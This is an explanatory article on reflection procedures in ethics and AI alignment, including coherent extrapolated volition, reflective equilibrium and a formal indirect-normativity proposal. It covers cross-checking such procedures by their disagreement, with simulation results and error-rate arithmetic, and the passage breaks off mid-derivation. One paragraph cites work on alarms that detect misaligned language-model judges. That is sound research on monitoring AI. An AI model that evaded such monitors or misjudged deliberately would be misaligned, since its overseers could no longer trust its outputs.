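# Disagreement between independently designed reflection procedures as a sign of error

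## Reflection procedures and why one might check them against each other

A reflection procedure is a specified way to get from the values and beliefs that a person or society holds now to those they would hold after thinking matters through under better conditions. The idea is old in moral philosophy, where several theories define the right answer to a moral question as the one that someone would reach with full information, or after bringing principles and particular judgments into line. In artificial intelligence research, some authors doubted that anyone could list human values and proposed giving a powerful system the result of a reflection process as its goal instead. In both fields, different people have designed different procedures, but nobody has a list of correct answers to check them against, and a procedure that has gone wrong might look much like one that has discovered something.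 One possible check is to design several procedures separately, apply each to the same questions, and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one of them has failed.

### Environment and strategy

Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The reflection environment is the set of options available to the person reflecting, including time, information, tools and other people. The reflection strategy is how that person uses those options, including which questions to ask first and when to consider the matter settled.

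Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable house by a lake, or something like a Google campus, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries to stay neutral between them. The person staying there can hold simulated conversations with historical figures, or run virtual-reality experiments on copies of themselves, for instance to find out what they would value if they had read the same books in a different order. At the end they give the adviser a precise statement of their values. Almost everything else about how to reflect is up to them. At the opposite extreme, Gloor imagines a fixed tree of yes-or-no questions, much like a personality quiz, which leaves the person next to nothing to decide.

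Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. Someone with a conservative strategy starts with convictions and tries to preserve them, while someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming any. No strategy can stay open-minded to the end, since the procedure must eventually produce an answer. Gloor holds that no place on this spectrum suits everyone.

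Designing a reflection procedure involves choices that have no obvious answer. One is whether the person should reflect alone. Years of solitude may warp their judgment through loneliness and boredom, but companions bring loyalties and a wish to impress. Another is whether the person should accept upgrades to their intelligence, since they might not trust who they would become. People ordinarily argue partly to compete for status, and removing that competition might make reflection purer, or it might disconnect their values from what motivates them in daily life. Gloor notes that even pausing the outside world has an effect, because fewer people may build their identity around a cause when there are no emergencies to respond to. Two careful designers could differ on all of these choices without either making an obvious mistake.

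### Examples of reflection procedures

The simplest design improves a single reasoner. Ideal observer theories in ethics hold that an act is right, or an outcome good, if an observer with full information and no bias would approve of it. Idealizing subjectivism applies the same idea to each person separately, holding that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. The input is a person as they now are plus all the relevant facts, and the output is what that person would want or approve of once idealized. In Gloor's terms, such theories describe a lavish environment and almost no strategy. They list conditions, such as full information and consistency, but mostly leave open how the person would get from the facts to a verdict.

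Reflective equilibrium is nearly the reverse, a method that comes with no special conditions. John Rawls coined the term, and philosophers trace the idea to Nelson Goodman. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates it with cases about killing one person to save five. Suppose a reasoner starts with three judgments:

- a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to stop rioters from killing five hostages;
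- a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five;
- a bystander on a bridge must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The reasoner looks for a principle that accounts for these judgments and considers the rule that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. This rule fits the first and third judgments but contradicts the second, so the reasoner must either abandon the judgment about diverting the trolley or look for a subtler principle. The reasoner keeps adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together. The procedure's input is a set of initial judgments and any background arguments the reasoner accepts, and its output is a revised set of judgments and a theory that systematizes them. Either choice in the trolley case is legitimate, and the two can lead to different equilibria.

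Coherent extrapolated volition applies to everyone at once. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first goal to give a superintelligent AI. The proposal starts from the difference between what people choose and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would go by what he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was, which Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, strengthens the first condition from knowing more to knowing everything the AI knew.

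Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition takes as input detailed knowledge of the minds of all living people. Its output is whatever their extrapolated wishes agree on, since the AI acts only where those wishes agree. That output may include a replacement for the whole procedure. Yudkowsky saw the design as a way to ask humanity which procedure it would want, and he expected the procedure to rewrite itself.

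Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to write down a goal of this sort exactly in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a description of a process that would settle its goals, instead of the goals themselves. Christiano considered his proposal the first precise goal that he knew of that would be "not terrible", but denied that it solved the problem of controlling AI. It uses brain-imaging data from one person to define a mathematical model of that person's mind. It then places the person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where they can build a pleasant place to work, create a community of colleagues, and take as long as they need.

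The proposal's author explained in the discussion thread *formalizing value extrapolation* that the process outputs a single number, which the AI tries to control. The number serves as a score, and the imagined person decides what it depends on. Gloor therefore describes the output as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. The AI doesn't need to run the imaginary process if it can reason about what the output would be.

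A post on the forum LessWrong, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objected that this design only formalizes how to hand the problem to simulated people, who would then have to work out how to extrapolate values. The description is fair. Yudkowsky's programmers must define extrapolation well enough to get started, whereas Christiano's design leaves nearly all of that work to the person inside the simulation.

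A long reflection, by contrast, would take place in the real world. It is a period, perhaps of centuries or longer, in which a civilisation that has dealt with the most urgent threats to its survival holds off on irreversible decisions while it works out what it values. This would be a reflection procedure for a whole society, though usually little is settled about who takes part, how they argue, or what ends it.

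### Why present judgment cannot grade the output

All these designs aim to give better answers than people would give today, which makes them hard to check. An engineer can test a new calculator on sums with known answers, but the questions with uncontroversial answers are the ones nobody needs a reflection procedure for. On other questions, agreement with present opinion is only weak evidence that an answer is right, since the procedure is meant to improve on that opinion. An answer that contradicts present opinion could be either an improvement or an error.

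Yudkowsky argued that if the abolitionists of 1800 could see the America of 2000, they might rejoice that slavery had ended, but most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. Their disgust would have been a poor guide to whether the country had gone wrong. One safeguard Yudkowsky considered is a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no before anyone irrevocably started the AI. The judge would face the same problem as the abolitionists, because Yudkowsky was certain that even a good future would contain something horrifying to people of the present. Yudkowsky left open whether the safeguard would prove necessary.

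Present judgment is still of some use. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, Fred, may never have heard of a paperclip, but he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with them. One participant in *formalizing value extrapolation* suggested putting reflection procedures through basic sanity checks. Such checks would catch gross failures but are weaker against failures that leave the reasoner sincerely convinced and the output looking respectable. Gloor describes several that could do so. An attacker might simulate someone's reflection in the hope of steering it. An argument might persuade people by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines, for example, a candy so delicious that many who taste it would give up all their other values for more, and would experience the change as a moral insight.

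In the thread on the 2012 proposal, its author conceded a subtler case. A person who finds they have infinitely powerful computers will soon realise that their situation is hypothetical, and may then change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. It is hard to say whether that change would be a distortion or an improvement, and the output would not show which it was.

### The cross-check

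A second procedure provides a different kind of evidence. Suppose a society wants considered answers to 100 yes-or-no questions of value and uses three procedures to find them. Procedure A is a fully informed individual, who knows every relevant fact and has as much time as they want. Procedure B is reflective equilibrium, in which a reasoner starts from judgments about cases, then adjusts those judgments and a set of principles until the two are consistent. Procedure C is a deliberating assembly, whose members hear the arguments, debate them and vote.

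One of the 100 questions is whether adding a happy life makes the world better. If a couple could have a child who would be happy, and nobody else would gain or lose by it, would the world be better with the child in it? Philosophers disagree, and many people feel drawn to both answers.

The cross-check has four steps.

1. Separate teams write full specifications of A, B and C without consulting one another, and fix them before anything runs. A specification covers the conditions, the reasoners, the method and the stopping point. A team that had already seen the other answers could adjust its procedure until the disagreement went away.
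2. Each team runs its procedure on the same 100 questions, and runs it more than once, changing only incidental details such as the order in which the reasoners meet the arguments. "Running" may have to mean something weaker than carrying the procedure out. Nobody can give a person every relevant fact, so the team responsible for A would have to estimate what such a person would conclude.
3. The teams compare answers question by question. A difference between A and B counts as a divergence only if it goes beyond the differences among A's own runs and among B's own runs.
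4. Investigators take up each divergence and look for its cause.

Suppose A's answer on the happy life is yes and B's is no. If the question has one correct answer, one of the two procedures got it wrong. The check is appealing because it can reveal this without anyone knowing the correct answer. Investigators might find that the person in A pictured the child's life so vividly that they ignored everything else. Or they might find that the reasoner in B adopted, early on, the principle that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone who would exist anyway, and never reexamined it. If they find no fault in either procedure, they have reason to doubt that the question has a single correct answer. If both answers had been yes, the check would not have signaled an error, though both could still have been wrong.

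Cross-checking the procedures is different from taking a vote among them. If A and C answer yes and B answers no, the vote returns yes and B's dissent is discarded. A cross-check reports the disagreement as a sign of error. B may be the only procedure of the three that avoided a mistake, and a vote cannot reveal this. A cross-check also works with two procedures, whereas a vote between two that disagree would end in a tie.

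Checking procedures against each other also differs from having a procedure inspect itself. Yudkowsky made self-inspection part of coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would use its greater intelligence to search for errors and for outcomes that people would predictably regret, and if the extrapolated wishes were against carrying out extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down. Such an inspection may catch many errors, but its weakness is that the procedure that may be flawed also does the inspecting. For example, someone who has tasted Gloor's candy will enthusiastically approve the result. Repeat runs of one procedure have a related weakness, since a flaw in the specification is present in every run.

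### Earlier statements of the idea

No single text founded the cross-check, and the closest statements of it appear in works on other topics. Gloor remarks in a parenthesis that if different runs of a reflection procedure produce different outcomes, this suggests that the way we reflect is unreliable. That inference is safer than the one the cross-check needs, because it compares runs of a single procedure. Separately designed procedures differ on purpose, so some of the disagreement between their answers may come from the designs. Gloor and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith also doubt that there is always a single answer to what a person's idealized values are.

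Freivogel makes a similar suggestion in defending reflective equilibrium. Critics object that people who start from different judgments will reach different equilibria, so the method could justify almost anything, and Freivogel's own computer simulations often did end in different places. Freivogel replies in part that real people need not stop there. If members of a group reach drastically different results, they should suspect that not all of them are in equilibrium and reassess their own positions in view of the others'. This reply draws on T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman's point that an equilibrium is always provisional and that awareness of disagreement can upset it. The advice is essentially the fourth step of the cross-check, applied to people who use the same method but start from different judgments.

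Yudkowsky came closest to comparing whole designs. Different workable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each stable and optimal by its own standard, or to essentially the same one. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stood out as best. The survey would take place inside a procedure that was already running, so it is closer to self-inspection than to a comparison between independent designs. Yudkowsky also wasn't worried by the possibility of several end points. If more than one proved satisfactory, any of them would do, as long as people ended up with a nice place to live.

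## Measuring how far two procedures diverge

The third step of a cross-check is to compare answers question by question, but different procedures often produce answers in forms that can't be compared directly. Christiano's procedure ends in a utility function, reflective equilibrium ends in a set of judgments with a theory behind them, and a deliberating assembly ends in a list of votes.

### Putting outputs into a common form

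The remedy is to draw up one list of questions and work out what each output implies about every question on it. For a utility function, each question has to name two outcomes, and the answer is the one with the higher number. The size of the numbers doesn't matter, because doubling them all or adding ten to each would leave every choice unchanged. For a theory, the answer is the yes or no that follows from its principles, or open if neither follows. For an assembly, the answer is the result of the vote, with a tie counting as open. Every procedure then yields a string of yes, no and open answers, and all the strings have the same length.

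This conversion loses information. Two procedures could give the same 100 answers for different reasons, and those reasons might lead to opposite answers on a 101st question. The conversion can also mislead if the assembly takes "better" to mean "what we should all aim for" while the utility function ranks outcomes by what one person would prefer. Opposite answers may then show only that the teams had different questions in mind, so the teams need to agree on the wording before any of them runs its procedure.

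### Incompatible and merely different

The philosopher Folke Tersman distinguished two ways systems of belief can fail to match, and Freivogel built a measure of each. Two systems are incompatible if claims in one jointly imply that a claim in the other is false. They differ if one contains a claim that the other lacks. Systems can differ to varying degrees, but they are either compatible or not.

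Suppose one reasoner's only conclusion is that a bystander may divert the runaway trolley, and another's only conclusion is the principle that a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. Their positions are incompatible because the principle forbids diverting the trolley, even though the two reasoners answered different questions. Now suppose one reasoner has a view only about the judge who might frame an innocent person, and the other only about the bystander on the bridge. Their views differ, but each could adopt the other's without contradiction.

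To test compatibility, Freivogel pools two outputs and checks whether the combined set is consistent, given the arguments that connect the sentences. To measure difference, Freivogel uses a weighted Hamming distance, which goes through the questions one by one and adds up penalties. A matching answer costs nothing, a question that only one side answers costs 1, and a pair of opposite answers costs 2. Dividing by twice the number of questions gives a figure between 0 and 1:

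distance = (2 × opposite answers + one-sided answers) / (2 × questions)

If procedures A and B give opposite answers to 12 of 100 questions, and only one of them answers another 6, the distance is (24 + 6) / 200, or 0.15. The 2-to-1 weighting is a judgment call, and someone who cares only about opposite answers could set the penalty for questions that only one procedure answers to zero.

The distance between two outputs does not determine whether they are compatible. A single contradiction among 100 answers makes two outputs incompatible at a distance of only 0.01, while two compatible outputs can be 0.5 apart if each answers only the half of the list that the other leaves open. A cross-check needs the distance to measure how much there is to investigate, and the compatibility test to catch conflicts that no single question reveals.

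### Subtracting the variation between repeat runs

Suppose procedures A and B each favour adding a happy life in half of their runs, depending on which arguments the reasoner meets first. If each team runs its procedure once, the two answers will be opposite half the time, even though the procedures behave identically on this question.

Repeat runs can correct for variation between runs of the same procedure. If each run answers yes or no, with a probability of yes of p for procedure A and q for procedure B, then independent single runs of A and B disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two independent runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two of B with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these last two probabilities from the first leaves (p − q)². For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, A and B disagree with each other 74% of the time, A disagrees with itself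 18% of the time and B with itself 32%, so the remainder is 0.49. If p and q are both 0.5, all three rates are 50% and the remainder is 0.

The correction requires a fair number of runs. If a procedure is equally likely to give either of two answers, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, so a team that stopped at three would mistake many unstable answers for settled ones. The repeat-run figures are also worth reporting separately, because a remainder of zero could mean either that two procedures reliably give the same answer or that both are answering at random, and only the second should worry their designers.

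### Which questions to ask

Any measured distance depends on the list of questions as well as on the procedures. Suppose A ends up ranking outcomes by their total wellbeing and B by their average wellbeing. The rankings coincide whenever two outcomes contain the same number of people, because the average is then the total divided by a fixed number. A and B will therefore agree about how to divide a school budget, and about most other things that people argue over today. They can disagree when the populations differ in size. Ten billion people at a wellbeing level of 80 have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of a trillion, so A ranks the larger population higher and B ranks the smaller one higher.

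The distance between A and B cannot exceed 0.05 if 95 of the 100 questions hold the population fixed, but it could be as high as 0.95 if 95 of them vary it. Neither figure is the true distance between the procedures. A list of familiar cases will tend to make procedures look closer than they are, because designers have those cases in mind when they write a specification. Unfamiliar cases may also be where a society most wants a considered answer. It would therefore make sense to settle the list before anyone sees an output, and to report distances separately for ordinary and extreme cases.

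Linked questions can also make one disagreement count several times. If A accepts the principle about letting five die and B accepts diverting the trolley, a list that includes both questions may show two disagreements where there is one underlying dispute. Adding ten more cases that depend on the same principle would raise the count again, though the procedures would be no further apart.

### A reasoner that a computer can run

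Nobody has run several full reflection procedures side by side, but philosophers have simulated simple versions of one. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) specified the method of reflective equilibrium in enough detail for a computer to carry it out. Their model starts with a pool of sentences about a topic, the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments connecting them. The reasoner's commitments are the sentences they currently accept. Commitments never include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in ways that only an argument would reveal. The reasoner also has a theory, a set of sentences that serve as principles and must be consistent given all the arguments.

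A formula called the achievement function scores each combination of commitments and theory:

Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A stands for account, or how well the commitments match what the theory implies. S stands for systematicity, which is higher when a few principles imply many sentences. F stands for faithfulness, or how far the reasoner has kept their initial commitments. Adding new ones does not reduce it. The three α's are weights that sum to 1. Each component equals 1 − x², where x is a count of shortfalls scaled to between 0 and 1, so a small x lowers the component only slightly.

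The reasoner improves the score Z in alternating steps, first choosing the theory that gives the highest Z with the commitments held fixed, then choosing the commitments that give the highest Z with the theory held fixed. They repeat these steps until neither changes anything, picking at random among tied options. The score never falls, and the pool is finite, so the process always ends. It can still end below the highest possible score, because no single step changes theory and commitments together. Beisbart and colleagues reserve the term "full" equilibrium for a state with the highest possible score whose commitments are exactly what the theory implies.

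Freivogel illustrates this with four sentences: the three judgments about the judge, the switch and the bridge, and the principle about letting five die. The reasoner starts with the three judgments, and the weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. If the principle is the whole theory, it contradicts one judgment, which counts as a shortfall of 1, and implies one sentence the reasoner has not yet accepted, the principle itself, which counts as 0.3. Dividing 1.3 by the four sentences gives 0.325, so account is 1 − 0.325², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, so Z is 0.942. Treating each judgment as a separate principle fits the commitments better but is much less systematic and scores 0.909, so the reasoner adopts the single principle. Next, giving up the judgment about the switch and accepting the principle raises Z to 0.994, whereas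 keeping the judgment would give 0.966. Another round changes nothing, and the reasoner ends in a full equilibrium that forbids diverting the trolley.

If the initial judgments stay the same but the weights change to 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, a combination that Freivogel used in other simulations, the same formulas make the three separate judgments the better theory, with a score of 0.972 against 0.951. The reasoner keeps all three and rejects the principle. This is also a full equilibrium, and it permits diverting the trolley. The two results are 0.5 apart on Freivogel's measure and give opposite answers about the switch and the principle. The weights are part of the procedure's specification, and the idea of reflective equilibrium does not determine them.

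### Repeat runs from one starting point

In this model, two runs from the same starting point can differ only because ties are broken at random. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, two rival principles each imply some of five other sentences, and the reasoner starts out accepting all five. The principles fit these initial commitments equally well, so chance decides which one the reasoner adopts. The two possible results agree on only one sentence out of seven. Their distance on Freivogel's measure is 0.71, more than the distance between the two trolley equilibria that came from different weights. A team that ran each procedure once could easily mistake a gap this large for a difference between procedures.

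The example was designed to be symmetrical, but ties are not rare. Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and drew two random sets of initial commitments for each. Of these 26,000 setups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77%, led to only one. In the other 23%, the same reasoner with the same starting point could reach different full equilibria by chance.

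Freivogel excluded the setups that never reached a full equilibrium, nearly half of the total, because critics of the method need to show that even its best results fail to converge. That is reasonable in a debate about justification, but a cross-check would have to compare whatever the procedures return, including results from runs that got stuck.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a reasoner who takes cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. The reasoner in Beisbart and colleagues' model instead surveys every possible theory before choosing one. A case consists of five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features on which other cases may differ from it. If the central case has all five features and the tolerance is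 one, the rule covers six cases. The reasoner has intuitions about whether some of the cases fall under the rule. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the reasoner can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, move the central case or adjust the tolerance.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave ten such reasoners the same cases and counted how many different equilibria they reached. Even reasoners with the same initial rule and the same intuitions often reached different equilibria. The more intuitions they had, the more they diverged, because each conflict between an intuition and the rule was another point at which they could diverge. The ten converged well only when they also shared a dominant way of handling conflicts, a ranking of which features mattered most, and the order in which they met the cases, and even then agreement was not guaranteed.

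Counting distinct equilibria is a stricter test than measuring distance, since two rules that disagree about a single case count as different. Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore checked whether the reasoners' final rules were nearly the same, and found that they usually lacked substantial overlap.

These reasoners never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it, which probably contributes to the scatter. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to guarantee that each reasoner would reach an equilibrium, but it also gives early decisions a permanent effect. In the other model, a reasoner can revise any commitment at any step. The variation between repeat runs therefore depends on how the modeller fills in the details of what philosophers regard as a single method, and a cross-check would have to measure it separately for each procedure.

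### Changing the starting point

Most of the simulation results concern people who use one procedure but begin with different judgments. To isolate the effect of those initial judgments, Freivogel looked at pairs of reasoners who faced the same arguments and each had exactly one possible full equilibrium, so that random ties could not explain any difference. In 648 of the 2,444 such pairs (about 27%), both reasoners reached the same result. In the other 73%, different initial commitments led to different results.

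Compatibility rose more clearly. Among pairs in which both reasoners reached a full equilibrium, the share with compatible positions rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the pairs that began incompatible, 27% became compatible, while 17% of those that began compatible became incompatible, typically because the only theories that could accommodate both sets of commitments were too unsystematic to be attractive.

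The rise from 7% to 31% somewhat overstates how much closer reflection brought people's positions. Freivogel counts two positions as incompatible if either one contradicts itself, which many of the random initial positions did and full equilibria never do. Part of the rise therefore comes from reasoners removing contradictions from their own views, which would happen even if they moved no closer to anyone else. The distance measure is less affected by this and shows a smaller change, with average similarity (1 minus the distance) rising from 0.46 to 0.57.

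In a separate simulation, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried every possible set of initial commitments, 2,186 for each. Typically about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, with only about 22 distinct results. This model therefore has far fewer equilibria than starting points, though critics had worried that there might be as many. But in all 30 cases, every sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and rejected in at least one other, so reflection eliminated most combinations of answers without settling any single question for everyone. Counting whole outputs doesn't show this, which is another reason to compare answers question by question.

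Baumgaertner and Lassiter found even less convergence. When their ten reasoners began with different rules, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Averaged over the other settings, the best result for groups with different initial rules was worse than the worst result for groups that shared one. Critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium mostly preserves what people already believe, a charge that Freivogel (2024) takes up in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?*

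These results are a reason to give every procedure in a cross-check the same initial judgments wherever its design allows. Otherwise a difference between A and B may come from whose judgments went in. A fully informed individual and a deliberating assembly cannot have identical inputs, but the teams could at least vary each procedure's inputs and measure how much its answers change.

### Changing the procedure

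The cross-check is mainly concerned with what happens when the inputs stay the same and the specification changes. Here the simulations offer less. Freivogel repeated the main analyses with other weights:

| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | One start leads to one result | Two starts lead to the same result | Compatible results | Distinct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 57% | 16 |
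| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 23% | 55 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 31% | 32 |

The share of setups with a unique result stays between 77% and 83%, but the influence of the starting point varies far more. With a heavy weight on systematicity, 57% of the final positions are compatible and only 16 distinct results remain. With a heavy weight on faithfulness, 23% are compatible and 55 distinct results remain. A designer can therefore make a procedure look more convergent by asking reasoners to put more weight on systematicity, and convergence produced this way would be a poor reason to trust the procedure.

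These figures compare reasoners who use the same set of weights. They don't measure how far a reasoner would move if they kept their initial judgments and switched from one row of the table to the next. Switching reverses the verdict in the trolley example, but one example isn't enough to establish how often that happens.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also varied the procedure by giving groups of reasoners different habits for resolving conflicts. Reasoners who usually adjusted their tolerance reached fewer distinct equilibria than those who usually moved their central case, and reasoners who picked a method at random did worst when they had many intuitions. The tolerance group's success is partly an artefact, because someone who keeps the same central case has only four tolerances to choose from and so can reach few equilibria. Some members of that group tightened their tolerance so far that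 their rule excluded every case, including the central one. As with Freivogel's weights, the published results compare the spread within each group but do not give the distance between the groups' answers.

*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) comes closest to comparing differently specified procedures. It compares four variants of Beisbart and colleagues' model, which combine two formulas for the model's three components with two ways of searching. The original formula uses 1 − x², a choice for which Freivogel and Cacean found no stated reason, and the alternative uses 1 − x. In the original search, the reasoner considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, while in the alternative they may change their attitude to only one sentence at a time, which is closer to what a person could do. All four variants ran on the same 200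 sets of arguments, with 20 starting points for each and 36 combinations of weights, for a total of 576,000 setups.

With the original formula, about 75% of runs ended at the highest possible score when reasoners searched widely, compared with about 35% when they changed one sentence at a time. Reasoners using one-sentence steps often stopped at a point where no small change would help. Their results worsened as the number of sentences grew from six to nine, while those of the wide searchers held steady. Repeat runs of the same setup could also end at different points. With one-sentence steps, a setup had on average about four possible endpoints under the original formula, but fewer than two under the simpler one.

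The wide and narrow searchers used the same scoring formula, so they had the same set of best states. Whenever only one of them reached a best state, they must have ended with different commitments or a different theory. The gap between 75% and 35% suggests this was common, but it does not give the rate of divergence, because the percentages pool all possible runs, which gives more weight to setups with many ties, and because two runs that both miss the best states may still end in different states.

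Changing the formula can also change the outcome when everything else stays the same. For the trolley reasoner with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20, the original formula gives the principle a score of 0.942 as a theory of the initial judgments and gives the three separate judgments 0.934, so the reasoner adopts the principle and gives up diverting the trolley. Under the simpler formula, the principle scores 0.821 and the three judgments score 0.834, so the reasoner keeps all three judgments. This is a divergence in the strict sense because the inputs are identical, there are no ties to make repeat runs vary, and the two specifications differ only in whether the formula squares a number.

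The simpler formula also makes the procedure very sensitive to whether account or faithfulness has more weight. Freivogel and Cacean proved that if account has more weight, the highest-scoring commitments always match the theory perfectly, and if faithfulness does, they always preserve every initial commitment. Two teams whose weights fell just on either side of equality could have nearly identical specifications and quite different procedures. To judge how far apart two procedures are, cross-checkers therefore have to run them, or at least work out what they would produce, rather than just read the specifications.

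None of this work measures error, because in all of these models the researchers generated the arguments, judgments or intuitions without designating any answer as correct. A run that stops short of the highest possible score has failed by the standard of its own formula. In the last trolley example, the reasoner with the simpler formula stops at a score of 0.875, although adopting the principle and giving up the diversion would have earned 0.95. But the score measures only how well the reasoner has met the demands built into the formula, and it will not persuade someone who thinks it permissible to divert the trolley. The scores also don't help in choosing between formulas, since each formula has its own. Freivogel and Cacean judged their variants on several other criteria, including consistency, and found that none was best on all of them.

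## What rates of disagreement reveal about rates of error

Suppose that every question on the list has one right answer. Philosophers dispute this for questions of value, but the cross-check is most likely to work if it is true. Suppose also that every answer is yes or no, and that a procedure's answer is the one it gives in most of its repeat runs. Each procedure then has an error rate, the share of questions it gets wrong. Without an answer key, we can't observe that rate, but we can observe how often two procedures disagree. The arithmetic relating disagreement to error comes mostly from medicine, anthropology and machine learning, where researchers often have to grade sources without knowing the right answers.

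### The least error that disagreement allows

Let e1 and e2 be the error rates of procedures A and B, let e12 be the share of questions that both get wrong, and let D be the share on which they disagree, which is also the share that exactly one of them gets wrong. Adding e1 and e2 counts each joint error twice, and joint errors produce no disagreement, so

D = e1 + e2 − 2·e12

When two procedures give different answers to a question, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. At least one procedure must therefore have an error rate of at least half the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 18 of 100 questions, they have given at least 18 wrong answers between them, and one of them has given at least nine. This holds whether their errors are independent or closely correlated.

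Agreement sets no comparable upper limit on error. A and B could both be right on all 82 questions where they agree, or both be wrong on all of them, so their average error rate could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a system of evaluation on this asymmetry between disagreement and agreement. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses it to design an alarm that sounds only when at least one judge must have fallen below a chosen standard. Corrada-Emmanuel compares such devices to smoke alarms, which detect a fire without showing what caused it or how to put it out.

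The bound can be applied to criminal trials, where the correct verdict is also unknown. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007) compared juries with judges without treating the judges as infallible. According to the Innocence Project's *Study: Juries often get it wrong*, judges in 271 cases recorded the verdict they would have given before the jury had finished deliberating, and judge and jury agreed 77% of the time. The 23% disagreement rate implies that the error rates of judges and juries average at least 11.5%. If judges are right at least as often as juries, as Spencer assumed, then juries are wrong at least 11.5% of the time, or right at most 88.5% of the time. The published maximum was slightly lower, at 87%, which follows if judges and juries are also assumed to err equally often and independently.

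### Fewer disagreements, more hidden error

To see how much the relation between errors matters, suppose A and B have the same error rate e, and let r be the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that A's failure on a question makes B's failure neither more nor less likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. By definition, r is the amount by which the rate of joint error exceeds e², divided by e(1 − e). Rearranging gives

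P(both wrong) = e² + r·e(1 − e)

Each procedure is wrong alone on a share e − P(both wrong) of the questions, and there are two procedures, so

D = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

With an error rate of 10%, the formulas give these results:

| Correlation between errors | Disagreement rate | Both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
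| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The procedures have the same error rate in every row. As the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.5, the number of disagreements halves and the share of agreed answers that are wrong rises fivefold. A team that revised its specification to resemble the other team's could lower the disagreement rate this way and mistake the drop for an improvement in accuracy.

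A disagreement rate of 9% is not enough to determine how often two procedures err. They could each err 4.7% of the time, independently, in which case only about one in 400 of their agreed answers is wrong. They could also each err 30% of the time, with a correlation of 0.79 between their errors, in which case more than a quarter of their agreed answers are wrong.

Correlations of about this size occur among sources that look separate. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculated that if their errors had been independent,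 unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli also expressed the correlation as a number of effective votes, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)r) for k judges with an average correlation of r. By this formula, the nine judges counted as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/r, or about 2.6 votes. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

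### What a third procedure adds

When procedure A answers yes and procedure B answers no, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement is equally good evidence against each. The overall rate of disagreement doesn't help much in locating the errors either, because it gives one equation for two unknown error rates. Even if their errors are independent, a disagreement rate of 18% fits two procedures that each err 10% of the time, a perfect one paired with one that errs 18% of the time, and combinations in between.

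A third procedure adds one unknown and two equations. Let a12 be the rate at which A and B agree. If their errors are independent, then e12 = e1·e2, and the agreement rate is 1 − e1 − e2 + 2·e1·e2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 produces an expression that factorizes:

2·a12 − 1 = (1 − 2·e1)(1 − 2·e2)

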